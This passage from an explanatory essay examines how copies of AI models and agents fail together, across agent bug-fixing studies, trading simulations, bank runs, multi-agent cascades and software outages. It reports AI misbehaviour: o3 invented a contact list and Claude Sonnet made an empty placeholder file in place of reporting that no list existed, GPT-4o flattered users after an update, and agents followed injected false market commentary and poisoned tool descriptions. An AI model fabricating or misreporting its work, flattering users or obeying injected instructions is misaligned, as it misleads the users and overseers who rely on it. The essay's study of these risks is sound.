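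All these tests require a single answer. An agent takes dozens of steps, and two copies could diverge at any of them. Mehta (2026), in *Consistency Amplifies*, tested whether this makes copies fail differently. Three models each made five separate attempts to fix each of ten reported bugs in astropy, a software library for astronomers. No two of a model's attempts at a bug took exactly the same steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 21 times out of 50, and 15 of those failures (71%) came from three bugs on which it made the same mistake in all five attempts. One of these bug reports called for removing an automatic conversion of data. In every attempt, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that it would be removed in future. GPT-5 made a similar mistake in all its attempts at this bug, and Llama 3.1, by far the weakest of the three overall, fixed it once.

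The 71% is less solid than it looks, because the 15 failures are really three events. Mehta himself decided which failures were misreadings of the task, and he knew which model had produced them. No model succeeded on the other two bugs, so perhaps the tests demanded something that the reports did not make clear. But the pattern is hard to explain by chance. If Claude's attempts had failed independently, each with a probability of 42%, five in a row would have failed on about 1.3% of bugs, or 0.13 bugs out of ten. Mehta's table of successes implies a correlation of about 0.8 between two Claude attempts at the same bug, the same as Chen found for single answers, and about 0.45 for GPT-5. So how alike the copies are varies a great deal from one model to another.

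A later version of the paper, *Confident and Wrong*, extends the test to 50 bugs and four models. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run on 19 of the bugs, and every fix failed. The same happened to Llama 4 on 33 bugs, and to at least three of the four models on seven. Extra instructions meant to prevent misreadings raised GPT-5's success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%. Mehta's earlier *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs, found that consistent behaviour usually went with correct answers, but not on hard tasks. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard task, its answer was marked wrong, and about 70% of those were genuine repeated errors. Uniform behaviour across a fleet of agents therefore gives an operator some reason for confidence on easy work but very little on hard work.

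### Rarer errors, more alike

Better models may make errors that are more alike, but they also make fewer errors, so it is not obvious whether two copies become more or less likely to both be wrong. Suppose an older model errs on 20% of questions, and the correlation between two copies' errors on the same question is 0.4. Its successor errs on 5%, but the correlation is 0.8. The chance that two copies are both wrong is m² + r·m·(1−m), where m is the error rate and r is the correlation.

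Going from two copies to a large population requires an assumption about how difficulty varies between questions. The table assumes a beta distribution, a common choice for such data, with the given error rate and correlation.

| | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 5% |
| Correlation between copies | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both of two copies wrong | 10% | 4% |
| If one copy is wrong, chance that another is too | 52% | 81% |
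| Questions on which over 90% of copies are wrong | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Each customer is much better off with the successor, and so is anyone who uses two copies and worries only that both will be wrong. But questions that nearly all the copies get wrong have become more common. The successor's error rate would have to fall to about 3% for such questions to be as rare as they were with the older model. If the correlation had risen only to 0.6, their share would have dropped to 1.2%, and the successor would have been better in every respect that matters to customers.

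The numbers are invented, and it is unclear whether real models resemble the first case or the second. The rise that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found was among different models, and it may not carry over to copies. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) offers more direct evidence about copies. It found that the errors a model repeats in every sample stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models grow. That looks more like the case in the table. But if the likeness of copies varies as much between developers as it did between Claude and GPT-5, no single trend may hold for all of them.

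### From shared answers to shared actions

These results show only that copies of a current model will often fail together when deployed with the same task and the same instructions. Real customers set different tasks. If two agents chosen at random face the same question on a given day with probability s, and unrelated questions otherwise, the correlation between their failures that day is s·r, since only the shared questions contribute. With r = 0.8 and s = 1%, the correlation is 0.008, which is tiny but close to the 0.01 that made a million agents equivalent to only about 100 independent ones.

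The danger from shared errors thus depends mainly on s. Quiz studies fix s at 100%, and nobody seems to have measured it for customers. It probably also varies over time. On most days agents work on unrelated documents, but a change in the tax rules or a widely read false report gives a great many of them the same thing to interpret.

Agents that give the same answer may also not all be able to act on it. Kim and colleagues had 20 models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and used the scores to simulate hiring. In one version, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview anywhere, but when each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

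In the other version each of 30 firms could hire one person, so 30 people found work whichever models the firms used. When all the firms used one model, they wanted the same people, who could choose among many offers and ended up at firms they liked better. The firms did worse, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired than when firms used different models. Firms did best with the newest models, which were accurate enough to make up for their similarity. Shared judgement therefore does the most harm where any number of decision-makers can act on it, as when every firm can reject the same applicant.

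There is some direct evidence about actions. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta repaired the code for ten of the bugs before the agents started, so the right response was to do nothing. All four models, each from a different developer, changed the correct code in most of their runs. This shared tendency to act would matter wherever an unnecessary action does damage. Outside such tests, and some simulated markets and laboratory games, researchers have mostly compared models' answers rather than their actions.

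There is even less evidence from real use. According to the newsletter TinyFish, hundreds of Claude agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another in eleven days. The job involved about 750,000 lines of code, and two further agents reviewed each file. TinyFish points out that the reviewers' approval meant little, since the reviewers probably misread the code in the same ways as the translators. It says the result was credible only because the project already had a large set of automatic tests, of which the new version passed 99.8%. Outsiders have since found 26 differences between the two versions that the tests cannot detect, though it is unclear whether any came from a misreading the agents shared.

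Few lines of work have such tests, and a shared misreading could last longest in those that don't. According to the same newsletter, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, accepts that agents built on one model may fail together but finds little evidence of this from deployed systems. A provider with thousands of customers could collect such evidence by counting how often the same mistake appears at many of them on the same day, at least for mistakes that customers report. It could also test whether customers' own instructions and documents make copies less alike, which the repeated-run studies could not do because they used one prompt for every run.

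## Trading, advice and bank deposits

Everyone who trades a share sees the same price and much of the same news, and every trade changes the price that the others see. A misjudgement that trading agents share can therefore spread through the price alone, without any message between them. In most other kinds of work, customers' agents have unrelated tasks on any given day, so a shared misjudgement rarely shows up in many places at once.

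### How a fall feeds on itself

Suppose that bad news about the economy makes share prices fall by 2%, and that many investors have agents managing their savings. The agents read the same news, and many decide to sell on the same morning. The usual buyers, who make a living by holding shares briefly and selling them on, grow wary when everyone comes to them at once, so they offer lower prices for smaller amounts. Each sale then pushes the price down further than it would have the day before, and prices fall by more than the news justified. The extra fall prompts agents that had not yet sold to sell too, including some instructed to cut their holdings once a client has lost 15%, and their sales start another round of price falls.

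How far the spiral goes depends on one number, κ (kappa), which is the further fall that selling causes for each 1% of fall. If the first fall is Δp₀, the second is κ·Δp₀, the third κ²·Δp₀, and so on. The total is

Δp₀ · (1 + κ + κ² + …) = Δp₀ / (1 − κ)

If each fall in price triggers selling that causes a further fall κ times as large, the total fall is the first one divided by 1 − κ, as long as κ is below 1. A first fall of 2% becomes 4% with κ = 0.5 and 10% with κ = 0.8. If κ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, which in practice means prices fall until the exchange stops trading or outside buyers arrive. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives this formula for investment agents. In the paper, κ rises with the share of the market the agents manage, the fraction of them that sell into falls, the strength of their selling rule, and the effect of each sale on the price.

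A shared model could make a spiral worse by making agents interpret the news alike, which enlarges the first wave of selling, and respond alike to the fall itself, which raises κ. But κ would also be high among agents built on five different models if their owners had all given them the same rule about a 15% loss. A shared model can also lower κ if it correctly rates shares as too cheap, because all the agents that use it then start buying.

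Past selling spirals involved simpler systems than language models. Before the crash of October 1987, institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", which used formulas to trigger sales as prices fell. A handful of institutions accounted for much of the selling. In August 2007, investment funds that had used computers to pick many of the same shares sold them at the same time.

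### The Flash Crash of 2010

The most often cited precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of US shares. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on its causes that September.

According to the regulators, the market was already nervous that afternoon when a mutual fund company used a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against falling prices. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume without bringing in lasting buyers,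 so the program sold faster. As prices dropped, many automated traders paused or withdrew from the market, and a few shares sold for a penny. The futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by three o'clock, about 15 minutes later, most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) presents the crash as an example of how algorithms with similar rules of thumb can act in step. The regulators' account only partly supports this. One company's program started the heavy selling, and the high-frequency traders' programs followed different rules. The programs reinforced each other by reacting to each other's trades, so the crash was closer to a cascade than to separate failures with a common cause. The sudden withdrawal of so many traders most resembles a shared response, since many of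 their systems paused automatically when prices moved too fast. The crash is therefore weak evidence about agents that share a model, though it is good evidence that automated selling can empty a market within minutes.

### Language models as traders

If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, buying it is the right response, and it does no harm if every agent buys. Ross and colleagues therefore split each model's trade into the part explained by the gap between price and value and a *residual*, which reflects whatever else influenced the model, such as a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. Independent residuals cancel out in a large crowd, but correlated ones leave some risk however many agents trade.

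To measure the correlation between models, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the price's volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario and, for each of the 21 pairs of models, calculated the correlation between the two models' residuals. A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, nearly half that of a single model.

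The better a pair of models did on general tests, the more alike their residuals were. Ross and colleagues modelled each pair's correlation using its average score and whether both models came from the same company. This explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs when the score came from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and a little under half when it came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. They conclude that buying from more providers does not address the main source of correlation, since two strong models from different companies behave more alike than two weak ones from the same company.

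The finding about companies is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only three pairs of models from the same company. The eight models with listed test scores come from four companies, two from each, so any seven of them include just three such pairs, and only a large effect would show up in so few. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could account for much of the trend with capability. A weak model's answers may also be noisier, which would lower its correlation with any other model. Still, the trend agrees with what Kim, Goel and their colleagues found in far larger sets of quiz answers.

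Next, Ross and colleagues had the models trade in a simulated market. It runs for 100 rounds and has a single asset, whose true value is 100 for the first third of the rounds, 120 for the second and 90 for the last. The participants are agents that all use one model, "noise traders" that buy and sell at random, and a market maker that quotes prices to both. The price rises when purchases exceed sales and falls when they don't. The agents see the price and its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. The researchers replaced more and more of the noise traders with agents and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

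The error fell steadily as the agents' share grew, with all three models tested. In a market with only agents, it was about 1.3 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value. Sonnet had the highest test scores of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price the least. Ross and colleagues remark that although the agents reduced the error on average, they also made the least stable moments worse.

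Part of this result follows from the design. Any trader who receives an estimate of the true value and acts on it will push the price in the right direction, and the agents only had to do better than traders who act at random. The simulation shows that the models use such an estimate sensibly, but not that they would do better than human investors, who also estimate what shares are worth.

In the last experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round. In one condition the comments were generic and pointed in no common direction, and all three models still tracked the true value better than the noise traders. In the other, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. The error then rose steeply with the agents' share, and in a market with only agents it was five to seven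 times the error of the noise traders alone. Every order had moved the price towards the true value when the comments were generic, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of those from Sonnet, the strongest model, did so when the comments were false.

The false comments were an instruction as well as a rumour. An agent that followed them would have valued an asset worth 100 at 70 to 75 and sold it, and a person who trusted the source would have done the same. When agents made up the whole market, no trader had a separate source or a reason for doubt. Each condition also had only three runs. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a falsehood does once it has reached every trader and most act on it, but not how often that would happen. Because all the agents read the same commentary, a mixture of models would have helped only if some of them had distrusted it.

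### Selling rules that act together

Kohli simulates financial advice for ordinary savers. Each client has an agent that reads the news, proposes a portfolio, checks the risk and places the trades. The market consists of 20 large US companies, with daily returns drawn from their real record between 1990 and 2022. The agents follow formulas and are not language models. Kohli sets how alike their opinions are, mainly from the correlation Ross and colleagues measured.

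An agent's opinion in this simulation has three components: one that all models share, one that only agents of the same provider share, and one that comes from the client's own circumstances. Kohli assumes that the client's circumstances account for 40% of the variance. Of the other 60%, 48% is common to all models, in line with the floor that Ross and colleagues found. Agents share the remaining 52% only if they use the same provider. The chance that two randomly chosen agents do so is the sum of the squared market shares, H. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide, which makes H about 0.66. The correlation between two agents' opinions is then

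0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

and the effective number of independent agents in a very large population is 1/0.49, or about 2.0. With the less concentrated market shares that companies' spending implies, the number is 2.7, and with a great many small providers it would still be only 3.5. These figures depend heavily on the assumed 40%, for which Kohli cites no measurement. General chatbot use is also only a rough guide to which models investment agents will run on.

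In the simulation, the savers' shared opinions did not cause violent falls in the market, even though millions of them behaved like two people. Kohli measures the *tail liquidation*, the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Concentrating all the agents on one provider did not increase it. Among agents with strong opinions, it was about 2.1% when every agent formed its opinion independently and 1.4% when all used a single provider.

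Most opinions about shares are comparisons. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells those of another, which changes their relative prices but hardly moves the market as a whole. The whole market falls only if agents move out of shares and into cash, and in the simulation risk rules make them do this. Half of the agents cut their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them once a client has lost more than 15%. All the agents estimate volatility in the same way and check it every day, so the rules tend to take effect together, whatever the agents think of particular companies. Clients also talk to their agents more after large price moves, which adds to the trading on bad days. Agents that work this way caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail liquidation as a simulated adviser that had the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month.

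Kohli then tried several remedies. Spreading each sale over five days cut tail liquidation by 24%, and spreading it over ten days cut it by 36%. Giving clients different thresholds, so that their rules took effect at different moments, cut it by 52%. A cap that limited the agents' combined trading to 10% of the market's daily volume once it reached 20% cut it by 35%. Combining five-day selling, different thresholds and the cap cut it by 63% at no measurable cost to the clients, and the cap then rarely took effect. Dividing the clients among ten equal providers changed tail liquidation by 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. In this market, at least, the shared dependence that Nagaraj and Lee warn about is mainly dependence on the same rules.

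A provider's market share made a large difference when the fault was confined to its own agents. Kohli made all the agents of one provider too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source might. The market fell by about 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When the same false reading reached the agents of all providers, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, whether it had one dominant provider or ten equal ones. Diversity therefore protects against a fault in one model but not against false information that reaches all of them, and the false commentary in the other simulation suggests the same.

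Kohli also replayed seven real crises with the agents added. The agents did not start the crashes in these replays, but they made sudden ones worse. If agents had managed a tenth of the market in 2020, that year's crash, in which these shares fell by about 40%, would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper. With the three remedies in place, it would have been about 2.5 points deeper, although the uncertainty range includes zero. The 2008 fall would have been slightly smaller, because the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom.

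The numbers depend on settings that Kohli chose. The simulation represents investors other than the agents only by a formula for how prices respond to trades, so no bargain hunters buy when the agents oversell and no speculators sell ahead of them. Kohli assumes the share of the market that agents manage rather than estimating it. Real language models may also apply their rules less exactly than the simulated agents do, which could make their sales less synchronised or introduce new kinds of mistakes.

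### Why other experiments find less herding

Two other studies seem to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had language models take part in a classic laboratory experiment on herding, in which each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. People in such experiments often ignore their own hint and follow the crowd. The AI agents did so less often and relied mostly on the hint. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank paper, finds that agents trained by Q-learning, which learn by trial and error which action works best, withdraw their money together, as depositors do in a panic, while language-model agents disagree more.

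Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with that of Ross and colleagues because the two measure different things. In the Federal Reserve experiment, herding means copying other traders, and an agent that trusts its own information doesn't herd. The hints differ from trader to trader, so such agents make different trades. In the market with the false commentary, all the agents had the same information and made the same mistake without copying each other. Which result applies to real markets depends on how much private information customers' agents have and how much weight they give it.

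*Ex Machina* found disagreement among language models that is harder to reconcile with the correlations Ross and colleagues measured, but perhaps not by much. A correlation of about one half leaves plenty of room for models to differ. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model before comparing them, which removes much of the disagreement from random sampling, whereas a real agent usually acts on a single answer. Moreover, a decision to withdraw is a yes or a no, so agents with nearly the same opinion can decide differently when the arguments are close to balanced. Q-learning agents repeat whatever has earned them the most, rather than acting on an opinion of this kind. When the last to leave loses the most, each of them does better by leaving early once the others have learnt to do so.

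Ross and colleagues and Kohli disagree about whether shared opinions can move a whole market, mainly because Ross and colleagues simulate a market with one asset and Kohli simulates one with twenty. Agents that share a low opinion of the only asset have nothing else to buy, so they push its price down. With twenty assets, they can move their money to the others. Kohli also assumes that each client keeps a roughly fixed proportion of wealth in shares, so an agent's ordinary opinions cannot easily lead it to leave the market altogether. When Kohli made the agents pessimistic about shares in general, their shared opinions did pull the whole market down. Real clients sometimes ask whether they should get out of shares, and if many of them asked the same model in the same week, the single-asset market would be the better guide.

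The concern about advice agents roughly involves language models in a market with many assets and automatic risk rules. Neither simulation combines these, because one leaves out the rules and the other leaves out the language models.

### Bank runs in minutes

A bank keeps only a small part of its deposits in cash and lends out or invests the rest. This works because customers seldom all want their money on the same day. If enough of them do, the bank has to sell loans and bonds quickly and at a loss, which gives the remaining customers a good reason to leave too. A customer who stays may therefore lose money if enough others leave.

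In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described how AI agents could speed up bank runs. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that he pointed out that customers have until now had to order each transfer themselves. An agent could notice that another bank pays more interest, or that its customer's bank shows signs of trouble, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, he said, their withdrawals could speed up a run so that it unfolds in minutes, before the bank can arrange enough cash or regulators can step in. Smartphone banking and social media had already sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*.

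The speed of withdrawals matters even if the total stays the same. As a rough example, suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits, can pay out $10 billion immediately, and can raise another $5 billion every hour by borrowing or selling bonds. If worried customers withdraw $20 billion over five hours, the bank never runs short. If customers' AI agents all request the same $20 billion within ten minutes, the bank has to stop paying about halfway through, although it could have met every request within two hours.

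Speed is also central to Danielsson and Uthemann's argument about AI and financial crises in general. Their 2025 game-theoretic model implies that AI makes crises faster and more severe, because AI systems draw on common data, act quickly and gain by doing what the others do. When a shock comes, each institution can stay, and perhaps buy cheaply, or get out. Those getting out should move early, because early sellers get better prices and early depositors get all their money. People need hours or days to gather information and persuade a committee. An AI system needs seconds, and if it expects the others to be equally fast, it has little reason to wait. Even if each system correctly judges that the others are about to leave, the institution that fails might have survived if everyone had taken a couple of days to think.

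Speed can also calm a market. If the systems predict that a shock will pass, they hold or buy just as quickly, and prices recover before people panic. In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, whether prices fall or recover depends on what the systems expect of one another, and a shared model makes it more likely that they all expect the same thing.

Deposit insurance and payment confirmation would both slow a run by agents. The United States government insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so an agent that takes this into account has no reason to rescue an ordinary household's savings from a troubled bank. It could still move them for a better interest rate, and banks that depend on customers who never compare rates would lose that advantage. OpenAI's dots make payments only if the user confirms each one. A run could happen within minutes only if customers had given their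 agents standing permission to move large sums, because having to confirm each payment would slow withdrawals to a human pace. Confirmation offers less protection if people get used to approving payments without reading them.

### What banks and supervisors report

Only the part of Barr's warning about permission has already happened. Large banks report that agents are trying to carry out transactions in customers' accounts when the bank cannot verify that the agent is genuine or that the customer agreed. Barr named no banks and gave no figures, so the attempts may be few, and they could come from fraudsters' software or from honest customers' assistants that cannot prove whose they are. He asked for strict authentication, the customer's explicit consent to each action, and technical limits on what an agent can do, according to Infobae. Consent to each action would also slow a bank run, although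 Barr asked for it because banks need to know whom they are dealing with.

Barr also warned that, in the future, traders who use a small group of models that learned from overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. A shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Ross and colleagues simulated something close to this. Barr cited research in which some self-learning algorithms colluded or manipulated prices without anyone telling them to. But he said that, as far as he knew, nobody yet uses generative AI at scale to trade autonomously. He was speaking for himself, not for the Federal Reserve. *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026) was, by his count, the fourth speech he had devoted exclusively to AI in a year.

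Three days earlier the Federal Reserve had published its latest Financial Stability Report. About 87% of the contacts it surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to CNA, the Singapore news outlet. They cited cyberattacks, the complicated financing of the AI industry, and the chance that disappointing profits at AI companies would pull down share prices generally, so the figure supports the fear of herding agents less than it seems to. Barr's remark about "self-reinforcing fire sales", reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*, also concerned a reversal in AI investments and the borrowing of hedge funds, and such a sell-off could happen even if no agent ever placed a trade.

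AI investment advice is more widely used than autonomous AI trading. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% used them to help with decisions about their portfolios. The survey came from the financial website Investing.com, so its respondents may be unusually active in the markets. Most of these users presumably still place their own orders, which slows them down, but many may be reading similar answers from the same few chatbots. Barr noted that people who take investment advice from a chatbot lack the protections that apply to advice from a financial firm.

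Supervisors might not notice if agents took on a larger role. When agents managed 15% of Kohli's simulated market, its yearly volatility was 19.7%, against 19.5% without them, and the difference appeared only in sudden falls. Kohli then tested possible warning signs in 240 simulated economies with different settings. Provider concentration did not predict later tail liquidation, but an index that combined the agents' total buying and selling with public prices accounted for 56% of the differences between economies. Data on agents' trades do not exist at scale, so regulators cannot yet calculate such an index and would struggle to establish how much of the selling in a sudden fall had come from agents.

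## How one fault spreads through software, infrastructure and public services

Outside the financial markets, one fault can reach many agents even though no shared price links them all. It can spread from agent to agent in a cascade, or it can reach each of them directly from a common cause. Cutting the links between agents stops a cascade but does not protect against a common cause such as a bad update, because agents with no contact still receive it.

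### When a fault dies out and when it grows

Suppose an agent puts a wrong figure in a report that k other agents use. Each checks the report and misses the fault with probability p. An agent that misses the fault builds it into its own report, which again goes to k agents. On average, the first faulty report leads to k·p more at the next step, (k·p)² at the step after that, and so on. If k·p is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1−k·p) faulty reports, counting the first. If k·p is above 1, the number tends to grow at every step. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to infections, and κ has much the same function in a spiral of falling prices.

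The table uses illustrative numbers to compare two fleets in which each report goes to three agents. One fleet's checker misses 10% of faults, while the other's, built on the same model as the agents, misses 60%.

| | Separate checker | Checker on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that receive each faulty report (k) | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that a check misses the fault (p) | 10% | 60% |
| New faults per fault (k·p) | 0.3 | 1.8 |
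| Average new faults at the fifth step | 0.002 | 19 |
| Average new faults at the tenth step | practically none | 357 |

If the checks miss faults independently, about one fault in ten in the second fleet still dies out by chance because the first few checks catch it. A fault also stops spreading when it runs out of agents to reach, or when a person or an automatic test stops it. But agents work fast. If each step takes a minute, the fault reaches the tenth step in ten minutes, before most companies would have called anyone.

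The average miss rate can be misleading, since a checker does not miss all kinds of fault equally often. Suppose the 10% of faults that the separate checker misses are all of one kind, which it misses every time. For that kind p is 1 and k·p is 3, so those faults spread faster than the average fault in the second fleet, while every other kind stops at the first check. An operator who had measured a miss rate of 10% would have calculated k·p as 0.3 and felt safe. This scenario is plausible because models that attempt the same task repeatedly often make the same mistake each time.

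Even careful checking may not be enough when many agents are exposed to the same fault. If a thousand agents consult the same online tool and each has only a 1% chance of accepting a false answer from it, a single false answer still produces ten new faults on average.

### What is known about connected agents

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, has published two reports on multi-agent systems. The first, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes six ways in which agents controlled by one organisation can fail together. An error can spread from one agent to the next, or agents can misunderstand one another. Agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, which the report calls *monoculture collapse*. Agents can also go along with another agent's mistake, misjudge what the others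 know, or work towards conflicting goals.

In one of the report's invented examples, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K. A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third rearranges the factory's schedule, and a fourth books a fleet of trucks. The company has committed millions by the time a manager notices, although the other three agents did their jobs properly with the figure they received.

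The other example takes place after a city-wide power cut. The agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of danger but too weak to carry a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. Demand surges and causes a worse blackout. A checker looking for mistakes in the first agent's message would have found none, because the message was correct as an engineer would read it.

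Gradient Institute staff have since written in *Scaling Sameness* that monoculture collapse was largely a theoretical concern when that report came out, and that evidence has begun to confirm it. But they rely mainly on Kim and colleagues' leaderboard study, which covers multiple-choice questions rather than agents at work.

The second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), was written for the Australian government and covers real systems in more detail. It lists three conditions that make cascades likely: the agents pass each other free text instead of filling in fixed fields, they share a model, and none of them compares the final result with the original task. The report cites an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest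 predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In the terms used above, p was close to 1. Since each agent had only one successor, k·p could not exceed 1, so an error could pass down the line but not multiply.

The best-documented cascade in the report happened by accident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name instead of reporting that there was no list. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Although people repeatedly told them it did not exist, the four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days looking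 for it before a person stepped in.

Only time was lost, but the episode is informative because the agents ran on models from different companies and this mix did not protect them. The fault also spread through a file, so a monitor that read only the agents' messages might have missed how it spread. However, this is one anecdote, and the models are now well over a year old.

How much these results matter depends on how many working agents are connected. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups and found that organisations rarely connected their agents deliberately in mid-2026. A company may have many agents, but each works for one employee, or several work in sequence with only one active at a time. The main exception is programming, where one agent often starts several helpers. Agents of different employees can also meet indirectly, in a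 shared document or calendar. The sample is small and the market is changing quickly, but if the sample is typical, k is near zero for most customers' agents today, and when many of them fail at once, the failures will almost always have a common cause.

Public tools are the most likely exception. Agents at many companies may call the same translation service or market data feed, and anyone who tampers with it can put instructions into its answers. The report describes how agents at dozens of unconnected organisations could be following these instructions within hours. This scenario is also invented, but researchers have shown that false tool descriptions on real tool servers mislead agents.

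### One update, many customers

The clearest recent example of one fault causing many failures is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes software that watches computers for signs of an attack. That day it sent its customers a new detection file that referred to 21 inputs, but the program on their machines supplied only 20. The program tried to read memory it had no access to, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

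CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. But machines that crashed every time they started usually couldn't download the correction, so staff had to go to each one, start it in a special mode and delete the file. About 99% were working again after ten days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

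No computer passed the fault to another, so this was purely a common-cause failure. A cascade followed in the companies' own operations. The software's maker corrected the fault within an hour and a half, and Delta Air Lines had most of its computers running again fairly soon. But the system that assigns Delta's crews to flights could not catch up with all the changes, and the airline went on cancelling flights for five days, longer than its rivals.

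An AI provider could correct such a fault more easily in one respect, because the model runs in the provider's data centres and the provider can restore the previous version for every customer without anyone visiting a machine. But restoring the model would not undo what the agents had already done. If they had approved the wrong invoices or overwritten records, each customer would have to find and reverse those actions, which could take as long as deleting a file from 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike also served only a small part of the market, whereas three providers account for over 80% of agent deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

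An OpenAI update in April 2025 showed how easily one fault can reach many users. On 25 April, the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans or applauding someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and took about a day to finish.

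OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The automatic tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

The update reached far more people than CrowdStrike's and did far less visible harm. Nobody has measured how many users acted on bad advice, and for a few of them the consequences may have been serious. But ChatGPT was mostly answering questions at the time, so a person decided whether to act on each reply. Flattery is also easy to spot, and people posted examples within hours. A customer-service agent that had become slightly too generous would attract less attention. If an update raised the share of refund requests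 it approved from 50% to 51%, a shop with a thousand requests a day would give ten extra refunds a day and probably attribute them to chance. Across ten thousand such shops, that would be 100,000 extra refunds a day.

A run of outages in November 2026 raised the possibility of a less direct common cause. On 13 November, Microsoft's email and office software failed around the world, and a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. In the following days, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also had failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The Microsoft outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected government agencies in Australia, Japan and the US, as well as OpenAI and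 Anthropic, which use Microsoft's office software (Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*).

Mark Warner, the vice chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, thinks that AI indirectly caused the failures. AI tools now find security flaws much faster than people can, so organisations hurry to fix them before attackers use them, sometimes installing several updates at once on systems that were never designed for such rapid change. If he is right, a few AI models caused failures at organisations that may not use those models.

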